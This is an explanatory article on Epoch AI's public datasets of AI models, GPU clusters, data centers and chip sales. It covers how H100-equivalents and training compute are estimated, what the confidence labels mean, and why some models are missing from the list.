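# Epoch AI and other public trackers of AI models, GPU clusters and chip stocks

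## What each tracker counts, and in what units

AI compute trackers are public databases that estimate how much computing capacity exists for artificial intelligence, where it is, who controls it, and how much of it went into particular models. "Compute" means computing capacity or computing work. It comes from AI chips, which are data center processors built for AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Companies disclose only fragments of what they buy and run, so most of the trackers' figures are inferences from company accounts, press reports, building permits, satellite images and analysts' estimates. The research institute Epoch AI runs the most detailed set of trackers, and several other organizations keep their own.

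Epoch AI tracks who owns AI chips separately from who uses them, and measures both in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total. For Google DeepMind, the lab that builds Google's Gemini models, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.58 million in December 2025, or about 8% of the same total. Google's other chips serve cloud customers, search and advertising. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, owns very little hardware, but its median estimate of 1.74 million was the highest among the five labs Epoch compared.

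These figures are compatible because they measure computing at different stages. Epoch keeps separate databases for chips sold, chips installed, chips owned, chips used, and the arithmetic operations performed for a single model.

### Epoch AI and its datasets

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on machine learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. Anyone may reuse all its data with credit under a Creative Commons license (CC BY 4.0). Of the donations with a stated amount in Epoch AI's *Our funding*, about 95% of the money came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026 and $2.74 million in March 2026 for the data center tracker.

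Epoch has also done contract work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It estimates the computing of all four companies, and it holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. Most of the listed jobs for the four companies concern benchmarks and model evaluations, which are not closely related to chip counts. Epoch publishes its methods and much of its code, so outsiders can redo the calculations.

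| Dataset | Launched | What one row stands for | Main units | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Models | Collected since 2021 | One trained model | FLOP | Papers, developers' reports, Epoch's own estimates |
| GPU Clusters | 2025, as AI Supercomputers | One cluster; a substantial upgrade gets a new row | FLOP/s, number of chips | News, press releases, existing lists of supercomputers |
| AI Data Centers | November 2025, as Frontier Data Centers | One site of one or more buildings | Megawatts, H100e, dollars | Satellite images, permits, company statements |
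| AI Chip Sales | January 2026 | One chip type in one period | Number of chips, H100e | Earnings reports, analysts' estimates, press reports |
| AI Chip Owners | April 2026 | One owner's chips of one type in one period | Number of chips, H100e | The AI Chip Sales totals, split by company disclosures and analysts' estimates |
| AI Chip Users | September 2026 | One AI lab at one year-end | H100e | Power disclosures, financial filings, analysts' estimates, Epoch's data center work |

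AI Models is the oldest and broadest of these, with more than 3,200 systems going back to 1950. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) distinguishes several subsets, so a claim based on the data should name the one it uses. "Notable" models meet Epoch's criteria for historical importance, "frontier" models were in the top ten for training compute at release, and "large-scale" models took at least 10^23 operations to train.

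Epoch AI has deprecated its *GPU Clusters* dataset and now points users to AI Data Centers, but many older claims still rely on its 500-odd entries. Many of those clusters do work unrelated to AI. When an owner expands a cluster substantially, Epoch AI adds a new entry and links it to the old one, so summing every row counts some chips twice.

Epoch AI changed its sources when it moved to AI Data Centers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the older list relied on public disclosures and media reports, while the new one uses satellite images and permits, which allow an independent check on capacity and construction. The first version covered 13 sites in the United States. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* now covers 99, and counts buildings less than roughly 10 km apart as one data center if they share a hardware owner or an operator.

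Two further datasets extend the series. AI Chip Components, which Epoch AI introduced in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), tracks the memory, packaging and silicon that go into chips. AI Chip Imports, launched in October 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, uses customs records to estimate which countries the finished chips end up in.

### Sold, installed, owned, used

A single chip can appear in four of these databases. For example, the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses Amazon's own AI chip, the Trainium2. Epoch counts each of these chips in AI Chip Sales under Amazon's designs once it has been delivered, and in AI Data Centers under New Carlisle once its building is running. The chip also counts toward both Amazon's owned capacity and Anthropic's used capacity, so adding those two figures would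 count it twice.

In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI uses "sold" to mean delivered, and aims to count chips that are ready to install, whether or not anyone has switched them on. For most chips the evidence is the vendor's revenue, which the vendor may book when the hardware reaches a server assembler, before the final owner has it. Epoch AI warns that installation then takes weeks or months more. The count excludes vendors' unsold stock but includes chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI considers the retired chips' effect on the total small because recent deliveries far outnumber older ones.

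The lag between delivery and installation matters because computing capacity is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at that pace too, a delay of one quarter leaves installed capacity about a fifth below delivered capacity. Company statements can be unclear about which of the two they describe. Amazon stated in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which Epoch notes could mean either delivered or operational. Epoch kept 1.4 million as its central estimate of deliveries by the end of 2025 and suggested an error of around 10% for the uncertain timing.

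AI Data Centers lists only the sites that Epoch has found and researched. Epoch estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity. A company's total installed capacity in the database counts only these sites, so it is usually well below that of its whole fleet.

Epoch assigns ownership by control more than by legal title. It credits chips to the cloud company that rents them out, and it may credit a technology company with hardware that outside investors partly own through a joint venture. It advises against using the figures to value a company's assets. The owner's nationality does not determine where the chips are, since American companies often build abroad.

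The estimates of use cover research, training and inference (running a finished model for its users), but only at five labs: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The median estimates for these labs at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Around 20 million had been delivered worldwide, so roughly 70% were outside the five labs, either held by other companies, used in cloud services and advertising systems, or waiting for a data center.

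### Operations, watts and intervals

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, while chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An H100 has a rated peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it would perform about 1.7 × 10^20 in a day at full speed. Epoch puts the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At their rated peak, 100,000 H100s would take 29 days to perform that many operations. In practice they would take considerably longer, since no real run sustains the peak.

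Power figures are also easy to misread, because they can refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is the peak electricity that the computing equipment can draw, and facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses. Epoch AI converts IT power to facility power by multiplying it by a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness, which is by default 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest data center operators, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for others. A site with 100 MW of IT power therefore counts as 120 or 140 MW of facility power. The 99 sites in the database total 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Both totals are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

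AI Chip Sales uses a narrower measure, the rated power draw of the chips alone. The Decoder's report on the January 8, 2026 release, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, put the hardware's requirement at over 10 gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives that figure before overhead for servers and buildings. A whole data center needs roughly twice the rated draw of its chips, so housing all of them would take about 20 GW.

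Most of the chip figures come with a 90% interval, a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Epoch's median estimate for Google DeepMind is 1.58 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 1.01 to 2.55 million.

Epoch usually gets such intervals from a Monte Carlo simulation. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a company spent between $1.0 and $1.4 billion on one chip type, and 90% sure that each chip cost between $9,800 and $14,700. The lowest spending and highest price give 68,000 chips, and the highest spending and lowest price give 143,000, but both inputs will rarely be at these extremes at once. The simulation draws a spending figure and a price at random, divides the first by the second, and repeats this thousands of times. If the two errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median is about 99,000 chips and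 90% of the results fall between roughly 76,000 and 128,000.

The order of two companies can be clear even when their intervals overlap. If both own Nvidia chips, part of each interval reflects the same uncertainty about how many Nvidia sold, which moves both estimates up or down together. Confidence levels also differ between datasets. For IT power, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a margin of a factor of 1.4 in either direction, at about 80% confidence. On the same bell-curve assumption, a 90% interval would extend to a factor of about 1.5.

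### The H100-equivalent

Epoch converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), based on the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, because counting chips makes little sense when one chip does several times the work of another. For example, Epoch estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs through its supplier Broadcom rose by about 65% in units in the third quarter of 2026 but doubled in computing power, because the mix had shifted to more powerful chips.

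The conversion starts from the peak number of 8-bit operations per second on the chip's data sheet. Eight-bit numbers are short and imprecise, which makes them fast to process, and Epoch believes the major labs now widely use them for both training and inference. Epoch uses "dense" speeds, but Nvidia tends to advertise speeds with "sparsity", a mode that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the headline number. Epoch therefore halves those figures, which for the H100 turns 3,958 trillion into 1,979 trillion. Dividing another chip's dense peak by 1,979 trillion gives its value in H100e, and multiplying by the number of chips gives the fleet's.

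Trainium2 has a peak of 1,299 trillion operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100, so each chip counts as about 0.66 H100 equivalents (H100e). Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips therefore come to about 920,000 H100e. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

For chips without an 8-bit mode, Epoch divides the chip's 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip that performs 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second would therefore count as 0.20 H100e. It would count as 0.40 if compared with the H100's 16-bit peak, which is about half its 8-bit peak. The lower value is fair for work that can use 8-bit numbers, but it understates the chip's relative speed on work that can't.

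Converting to H100e can also change a growth rate. OpenAI's disclosed power capacity rose from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, a little under tenfold. Epoch estimates that the same fleet grew about 17-fold in H100e, because newer chips do more operations per watt. Power capacity is the more useful measure for assessing demand on the electricity grid, while H100e is better for estimating how many experiments OpenAI can run.

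H100e measures a chip's arithmetic speed and leaves out nearly everything else. The H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, has 141 GB of memory compared with the H100's 80 GB, but it counts as one H100e because its rated speed is the same. The difference matters a lot for inference, because a model that writes text must repeatedly fetch its parameters from memory, which often leaves the arithmetic units idle. In November 2026 Epoch published an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

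Utilization also depends on how the chips are arranged. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an Nvidia design that splits inference between two groups of processors, one for the memory-heavy phase and one for the arithmetic-heavy phase. The design raises utilization considerably without changing the rated peak, so the H100e count would not change either.

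Epoch accepts that the measure is an imperfect proxy but defends operations per second as the single most useful metric, since AI chips are built to perform operations. That seems right for sizing a fleet or following growth over several years. It is a weaker basis for ranking two companies that use different chip families and whose totals differ by 20%, because software and networking can easily change actual speed by more than that.

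## Estimating the computing used to train a model

Developers seldom publish how many operations it took to train a model. Epoch AI has a training compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in AI Models, or 38%. It uses the developer's own figure if there is one. *Estimation*, part of Epoch's documentation, describes the alternatives. Epoch prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data. If it lacks either number, it multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. If the developer doesn't disclose enough for either method, Epoch can infer a rough figure from scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities.

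### Counting the operations

When a developer reports how much computing it used to train a model, Epoch AI has little to estimate. For example, its list of models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train gives Inflection-2 the same 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP that its developer, Inflection AI, announced. Some developers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Epoch doubles their figures to match chip makers' ratings, which count two. Epoch doesn't adjust for precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, even though chips can perform far more 8-bit operations per second.

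Without a reported figure, Epoch counts. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it stores what it has learned in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results, which makes two operations per parameter. This is the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

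training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes over the data

The rule is an approximation. Epoch also counts the operations layer by layer for the translation model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That count comes to 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Applying the short rule to all 213 million of the model's parameters gives 9.6 × 10^18, or 38% more. The rule overcounts here because about 62 million of the parameters are in lookup tables, which the model reads without multiplying anything. Such tables make up a much smaller share of a large model. On very long texts the rule gives too low a figure, because comparing each token with the others takes extra operations but no extra parameters.

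The formula needs a further correction for many recent models, which use a mixture-of-experts design. In these models, some layers consist of many small networks ("experts"), and each token passes through only a few of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a version with shared experts, which process every token, and routed experts, which the model selects for each token. Experts that a token skips perform no operations on it, so the formula should include only the active parameters, meaning those used to process each token.

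For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the inputs for Kimi K2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that it released in July 2025. Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The token count covers all the text the model processed, so there is no need to multiply by the number of passes:

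6 × 32 × 10^9 × 15.5 × 10^12 ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Someone who used the total parameters by mistake would get 9.3 × 10^25, about 31 times too many.

Even with the right inputs, the estimate covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It may also omit parts of the model that exist mainly for training. For example, DeepSeek adds modules to its models that learn to predict several tokens ahead, and a published count of active parameters may not include them.

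### Chips, time and utilization

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilization, which is the share of that peak that the run achieved. Epoch's worked example is iGPT-L, one version of ImageGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2020 to generate images. OpenAI stated that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day or any equivalent combination. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Epoch assumes a utilization of 0.3:

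2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Two of these inputs, the number format and the utilization, are assumptions. OpenAI didn't state the format, and Epoch chose 16-bit because a major company was likely to be using it by 2020. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50% utilization, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At 50%, training iGPT-L would have taken 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

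Epoch has to guess the utilization for most models, so it prefers to count operations when it can. According to its documentation, only 63 models have a recorded value for its preferred measure of utilization, which excludes operations that don't contribute to the finished model. When a developer gives no value, Epoch bases its guess on similar models from the same period.

The number format can affect the estimate more than utilization does. According to OpenAI's model card, training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in 2025, took 2.1 million H100-hours. At 40% utilization, that is 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP if OpenAI trained the model in 8-bit numbers, but 3.0 × 10^24 if it used 16-bit numbers.

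When a developer publishes enough detail for both methods, analysts can check one against the other. Meta trained Llama 2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, and used about 1.72 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Counting operations gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The hardware method gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 40% utilization. The results differ by 9%, but Llama 2-70B is one of the best-documented models in the database.

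Sometimes the only clue to a model's training compute is its training cost. Epoch estimated the compute of Mistral Large, a French model, from its known training cost and the prices of the cloud provider Scaleway. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars". It estimated a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, with the top about nine times the bottom.

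### Working back from benchmark scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, so a score gives some indication of training compute. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near the maximum score, to the results of models whose training compute is known. To estimate the compute of another model, it finds the point on the curve that matches the model's score and takes the compute at that point. For its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI uses the median of these estimates across all available benchmarks.

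Suppose the curve for a benchmark passes through a score of 50% at 10^24 FLOP, 82% at 10^25 and 95% at 10^26. Near a score of 50%, one more percentage point raises the compute estimate by about 6%, while moving from 95% to 96% raises it by about 43%. A benchmark on which the leading models are close to a perfect score is therefore nearly useless for estimating training compute.

Epoch tested the method by hiding the compute of one model at a time and estimating it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1-405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, against a true value of 3.8 × 10^25. It did much worse on DeepSeek-V2, giving 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP against a true value of 1.0 × 10^24.

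The method is likely to overestimate compute, as it did for DeepSeek-V2, whenever a developer gets more performance out of each operation than the makers of the reference models did. Epoch reduces this bias by using only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It declined to apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the model came out later than the others and better algorithms would probably have made the result too high. Epoch also excludes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they do a lot of additional computing when they answer a question, which can raise their scores without any more training. The average error of 2.2 comes from models whose developers disclosed their compute, so it may understate the error for companies that keep their methods secret.

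Epoch advises researchers who study how benchmark scores depend on compute to leave these estimates out. Epoch derived the compute figures from the scores, so the points will lie close to its fitted curve however much compute the models actually used. If a company trained an excellent model with a tenth of the usual computing, the method would still assign it roughly the usual amount, and the data would not show the gain in efficiency. Each entry in the database has a field for the estimation method, so these models are easy to filter out.

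### What the confidence labels mean

Epoch gives entries in AI Models one of three main confidence labels, and each stands for a 90% interval:

| Label | Error in either direction | Interval around 10^25 FLOP | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Up to 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | Reported figure, or only the utilization is unknown |
| Likely | Up to 10 times | 10^24 to 10^26 | Number format also unknown |
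| Speculative | Up to about 31 times | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 | Leaks, or plausible ranges for undisclosed inputs |

The labels have had this meaning since June 19, 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. An estimate can still be labeled Confident if utilization is unreported, because utilization usually falls within a narrow range, 0.3 to 0.5. Other missing details can lower the label to Likely, as with MedBERT, a medical language model. Its developers reported a week of training on one V100 but not the number format or whether they had used the chip's faster matrix circuits, which could change the result fourfold. Speculative estimates can also come from benchmark scores, or from statements as vague as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points. Epoch AI marks Speculative estimates on its graph with a small question mark.

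Each entry has one confidence label, which describes the most uncertain of three fields: training compute, parameters and dataset size. A model with an exact, published parameter count can therefore be labeled Speculative because Epoch had to guess its compute. Fields without a value don't affect the label, so an entry with a parameter count but no compute estimate can still be labeled Confident. Quoting the label accurately therefore requires checking which fields are filled in.

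Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threefold error in an estimate corresponds to about eight months of growth, and a 31-fold error to a little over two years.

Two models are also hard to rank when both estimates are Speculative. The list of models above 10^25 FLOP puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 and its Claude Sonnet 4 at 5.0 × 10^25, and marks both as Speculative. That list has its own set of precision labels, so the database's factor of 31 may not apply to it. If it does, the interval for Opus 4 runs from 4.8 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^27, and the one for Sonnet 4 from 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27. If the errors are also independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that Opus 4 took more computing is only about 64%. Under the same assumptions, the higher of two Speculative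 estimates would have to be over 40 times the lower one for a 90% chance that the order is right. For two Confident estimates, a factor of about 3.4 would be enough.

It is reasonable to believe that Opus 4 took more computing to train, because there is better evidence for this than the two estimates alone. Opus 4 is the larger of two models from the same company and generation, and Epoch started both estimates from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the error probably moves them up or down together. This evidence doesn't justify claiming that Opus 4 took three times as much.

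The factor of 31 shouldn't be taken too literally either. The top of the interval for Opus 4 is about nine times the largest training run that Epoch knows of, and Epoch's note on the model gives a much narrower range, from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. An entry's notes often contain more information than its label, so they are worth reading before relying on a Speculative figure.

### GPT-4 and the leaked hardware figures

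OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but, citing competition and safety, left the model's size, hardware and training compute out of its technical report. Outsiders' knowledge of its training comes from leaked data. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the research firm SemiAnalysis analyzed the data, which pointed to about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days.

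An A100 has a peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, 25,000 of them would perform 6.4 × 10^25 operations in 95 days. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25, a utilization of about 33%. Training times of 90 to 100 days and utilizations of 30% to 50% give a range of 1.8 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^25.

If the leak is accurate, Epoch's figure is probably within a factor of two, which would be good enough for a Confident label. But Epoch uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative entry, because the number of chips and the training time both come from secondhand reports. That seems right, since a leak could describe a plan that changed or a different training run, and no calculation with the leaked numbers would reveal the mistake.

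Other estimates depend on the one for GPT-4. Inflection AI stated that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which by Epoch's figure would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch entered 1.0 × 10^25 instead, assuming that the model took at least as much compute as Inflection-2, which it outperforms. GPT-4 has also become a unit of measurement. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. If GPT-4 took twice as many operations as estimated, the correct number would be 11 or 12.

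### Why Epoch thinks GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute roughly 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke this pattern and probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released months earlier.

Two kinds of evidence give different estimates of the computing used to train GPT-4.5. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days (both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile). Epoch AI based the cluster size partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, the two low values give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the two high values give 5.6 × 10^26. The list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes a much lower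 figure, 6.4 × 10^25, among its estimates from benchmark scores.

The hardware evidence looks stronger, and Epoch preferred it when estimating the cost of GPT-4.5. A remark by Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, also supports it. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes him as saying that the computing OpenAI needed "was not available as part of one cluster" and that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump". If he meant ten times the training compute of GPT-4, Epoch's figure for GPT-4 implies about 2.1 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5, which is well inside the hardware range.

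Epoch had no comparable information about chips or model size for GPT-5, so it argued from what OpenAI could do and had reason to do. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computing on pretraining as on post-training, which covers everything they do to a model afterwards. Around September 2024, they learned to get much more out of post-training by using it to teach models to reason at length. Epoch estimates that the new techniques allowed a developer to cut pretraining roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, a developer that used to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

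This shows that OpenAI could have beaten GPT-4.5 with less computing, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI wouldn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and get something better still. Epoch thinks OpenAI was short of time. Scaling up post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and high-quality training data, which takes time to create. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw that as "a big disaster".

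The time pressure is the most convincing part of the argument. The tenfold saving is less convincing because Epoch says that it estimated the number from limited data and that the effect varies by benchmark. The conclusion could still hold even if that estimate is far off. If GPT-5 started from a model the size of GPT-4o, whose training Epoch puts at 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and OpenAI used the same amount again for post-training, the total would be 2 × 10^25 to 1 × 10^26 FLOP. That is still below the low end of the hardware-based range for GPT-4.5. But the benchmark-based figure for GPT-4.5 falls in the middle of the GPT-5 range, so anyone who trusts that figure more than the hardware estimate has little basis for ranking the two models. A larger starting model would also weaken the argument, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed which one it used.

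Epoch's claim covers only the final training run, the one that produced the released model. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more computing to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, because OpenAI's research and development spending on compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also expected the decline to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably using more training compute than GPT-4.5.

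### Reinforcement learning and other later training

Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Epoch's figure for training compute includes pretraining, fine-tuning and, if the developer built on an existing model, the computing used to train that base model. Its documentation also lists a separate field for fine-tuning compute. A copy of the dataset on DataHub, a site that hosts public data, was updated in March 2026 and has a field called "Post-training compute" that explicitly covers both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

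Information on later training is scarce. The documentation lists a base model for 709 of the 3,731 entries but a fine-tuning figure for only 260. When developers publish the number of pretraining tokens but nothing about later stages, the usual calculation covers only pretraining, even though the field's definition is broader.

The computing used for reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate. Generating the model's attempts takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training on those tokens takes another six. For a model like Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters, generating and training on a trillion tokens would add 8 × 32 × 10^9 × 10^12, or about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 9% of its pretraining compute. But developers may discard many attempts without training on them, so the total would be uncertain even if they published the number of tokens generated.

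When post-training took about 1% as much computing as pretraining, leaving it out of an estimate made almost no difference. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, including o1, Epoch AI assumed that post-training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model. It has also cited an estimate that reasoning training could grow tenfold every four months. Starting from 1%, and with pretraining held constant, reasoning training would match pretraining after eight months, and an estimate that counted only pretraining would then miss half the total. Epoch thought such growth could last about a year at most, since reinforcement learning would soon take up a large part of the computing available for training.

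It can also be unclear which computing to count. A company can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the computing used to train the larger one. Including it would make the small model's total very large, and would count the same operations twice if both models are in the database. But if it is left out, the total understates the computing that a company with no large model to start with would need to produce the small one.

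The estimate leaves out failed runs and experiments, which can cost more than the final run. At rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, the ranges for GPT-4.5's chip count and training time imply a cost between $0.13 billion and $1.2 billion. Even the top of that range is less than a quarter of the roughly $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. Epoch has since made the same comparison for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, taking most of the final-run costs from its own database. If those entries leave out some reinforcement learning, the comparison understates the final runs' share of spending.

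## Judging which models are missing from the list

The models missing from AI Models are not a random sample, so the gaps can distort model counts, growth rates and developers' shares. They matter little to someone looking up a single model.

### How a model gets in

On June 13, 2026, the database had 3,545 entries, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. It has since grown to 3,731. Epoch finds candidates in literature reviews, conference papers, news coverage, announcements from the major labs and benchmark results, and runs an automated search for new releases every week. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) describes a broader search for large models, which also used search engines in 15 languages other than English and found many unfamiliar models through Baidu, a Chinese search engine.

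To enter the database, a model needs only reliable documentation, a learning component and an actual training run. Epoch marks it as notable if it meets at least one of these criteria:

- record performance, usually on a recognized benchmark (for example, one with at least 100 citations)
- more than 1,000 citations
- more than a million monthly users
- historical importance
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater

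Epoch's staff can also add models they judge equally notable. The cost criterion gets stricter as training gets more expensive. If the most expensive model so far cost $500 million to train, a new one has to cost at least $5 million to meet the criterion.

The entry counts below come from Epoch AI's *Records*:

| Subset | Rule | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| All models | Documented and actually trained | 3,731 |
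| Notable | At least one criterion above | 1,128 |
| Large-scale | At least 10^23 FLOP | 521, including possible cases |
| Frontier | Top 10 in training compute at release | 138 |

Epoch's pages give conflicting versions of two of these rules. The main page for the dataset sets the citation threshold at 1,000, but the documentation sets it at 5,000. The main page also defines frontier models as the top 10, while the documentation of the individual fields says the top 5. In April 2025 the main page also used the top 5, so Epoch AI probably widened the definition later without updating the other page. Anyone who needs a fixed definition can rank the models by training compute and choose a cutoff, but that ranking will leave out models without a compute estimate. If three of those used more compute than the model listed tenth, that model is really thirteenth.

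The choice of subset can change a count a lot. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at least 324 models had probably taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train as of May 2025, but fewer than half of them (156) were notable.

### Unreleased, undisclosed and late models

Epoch can't list a model that nobody outside the company knows about. An announcement is enough, even before release. For example, Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch describes as still in training. But Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that labs may build large models in secret, and they don't know how many have. They also had trouble with business software and cybersecurity products, whose makers rarely explain what model is inside.

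Epoch AI thinks that the largest models at any given time are probably public and that smaller ones are more likely to be missing. That is plausible as long as companies sell their best models. It would be wrong if a lab kept its largest model private and used it to produce training data for smaller ones. Either way, unreleased models make the count too low. Because labs release models some time after training them, each new record also appears later than it was set.

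A released model may have an entry but no compute figure if its developer publishes neither its size nor the amount of training data. Any analysis that needs that figure then leaves the model out. For 2023, Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models (models that their developers trained from scratch), but had compute figures for only 44. Since 2010, the yearly number of notable base models has grown by 12% a year, while the number with a known compute figure has grown by 18%, so an analyst who counts only the models with compute figures will overestimate how fast the field is growing.

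Late additions have the opposite effect on growth, because the most recent models are undercounted until they are added. Epoch aims to add major models within two weeks of release, but less prominent ones can take months. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, used Epoch's data as of February 12, 2026 and reported that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. Its breakdown by type of access shows 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025.

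That drop may not be real. The full chapter attributes 50 notable models in 2025 to the United States and 30 to China, but Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter has 59 and 35. Stanford HAI doesn't explain the difference, but late additions could have caused it. The web page counts 14 more models, several times the reported decline of three, although the 2024 figure may have risen too. The American share of the two countries' total is 63% in both versions, so the discrepancy affects the trend much more than the shares.

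### One name, several models

Developers sometimes retrain a model and keep selling it under the same name. Epoch adds dates to some names to tell versions apart, as in GLM-4 (0116), a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. When a family has many versions, Epoch prefers the one that used the most compute and adds others only if they are notable themselves. If a company doesn't reveal that an update involved a new training run, the database will probably have one entry where there should be two, and the compute figure may be for a version no longer on sale.

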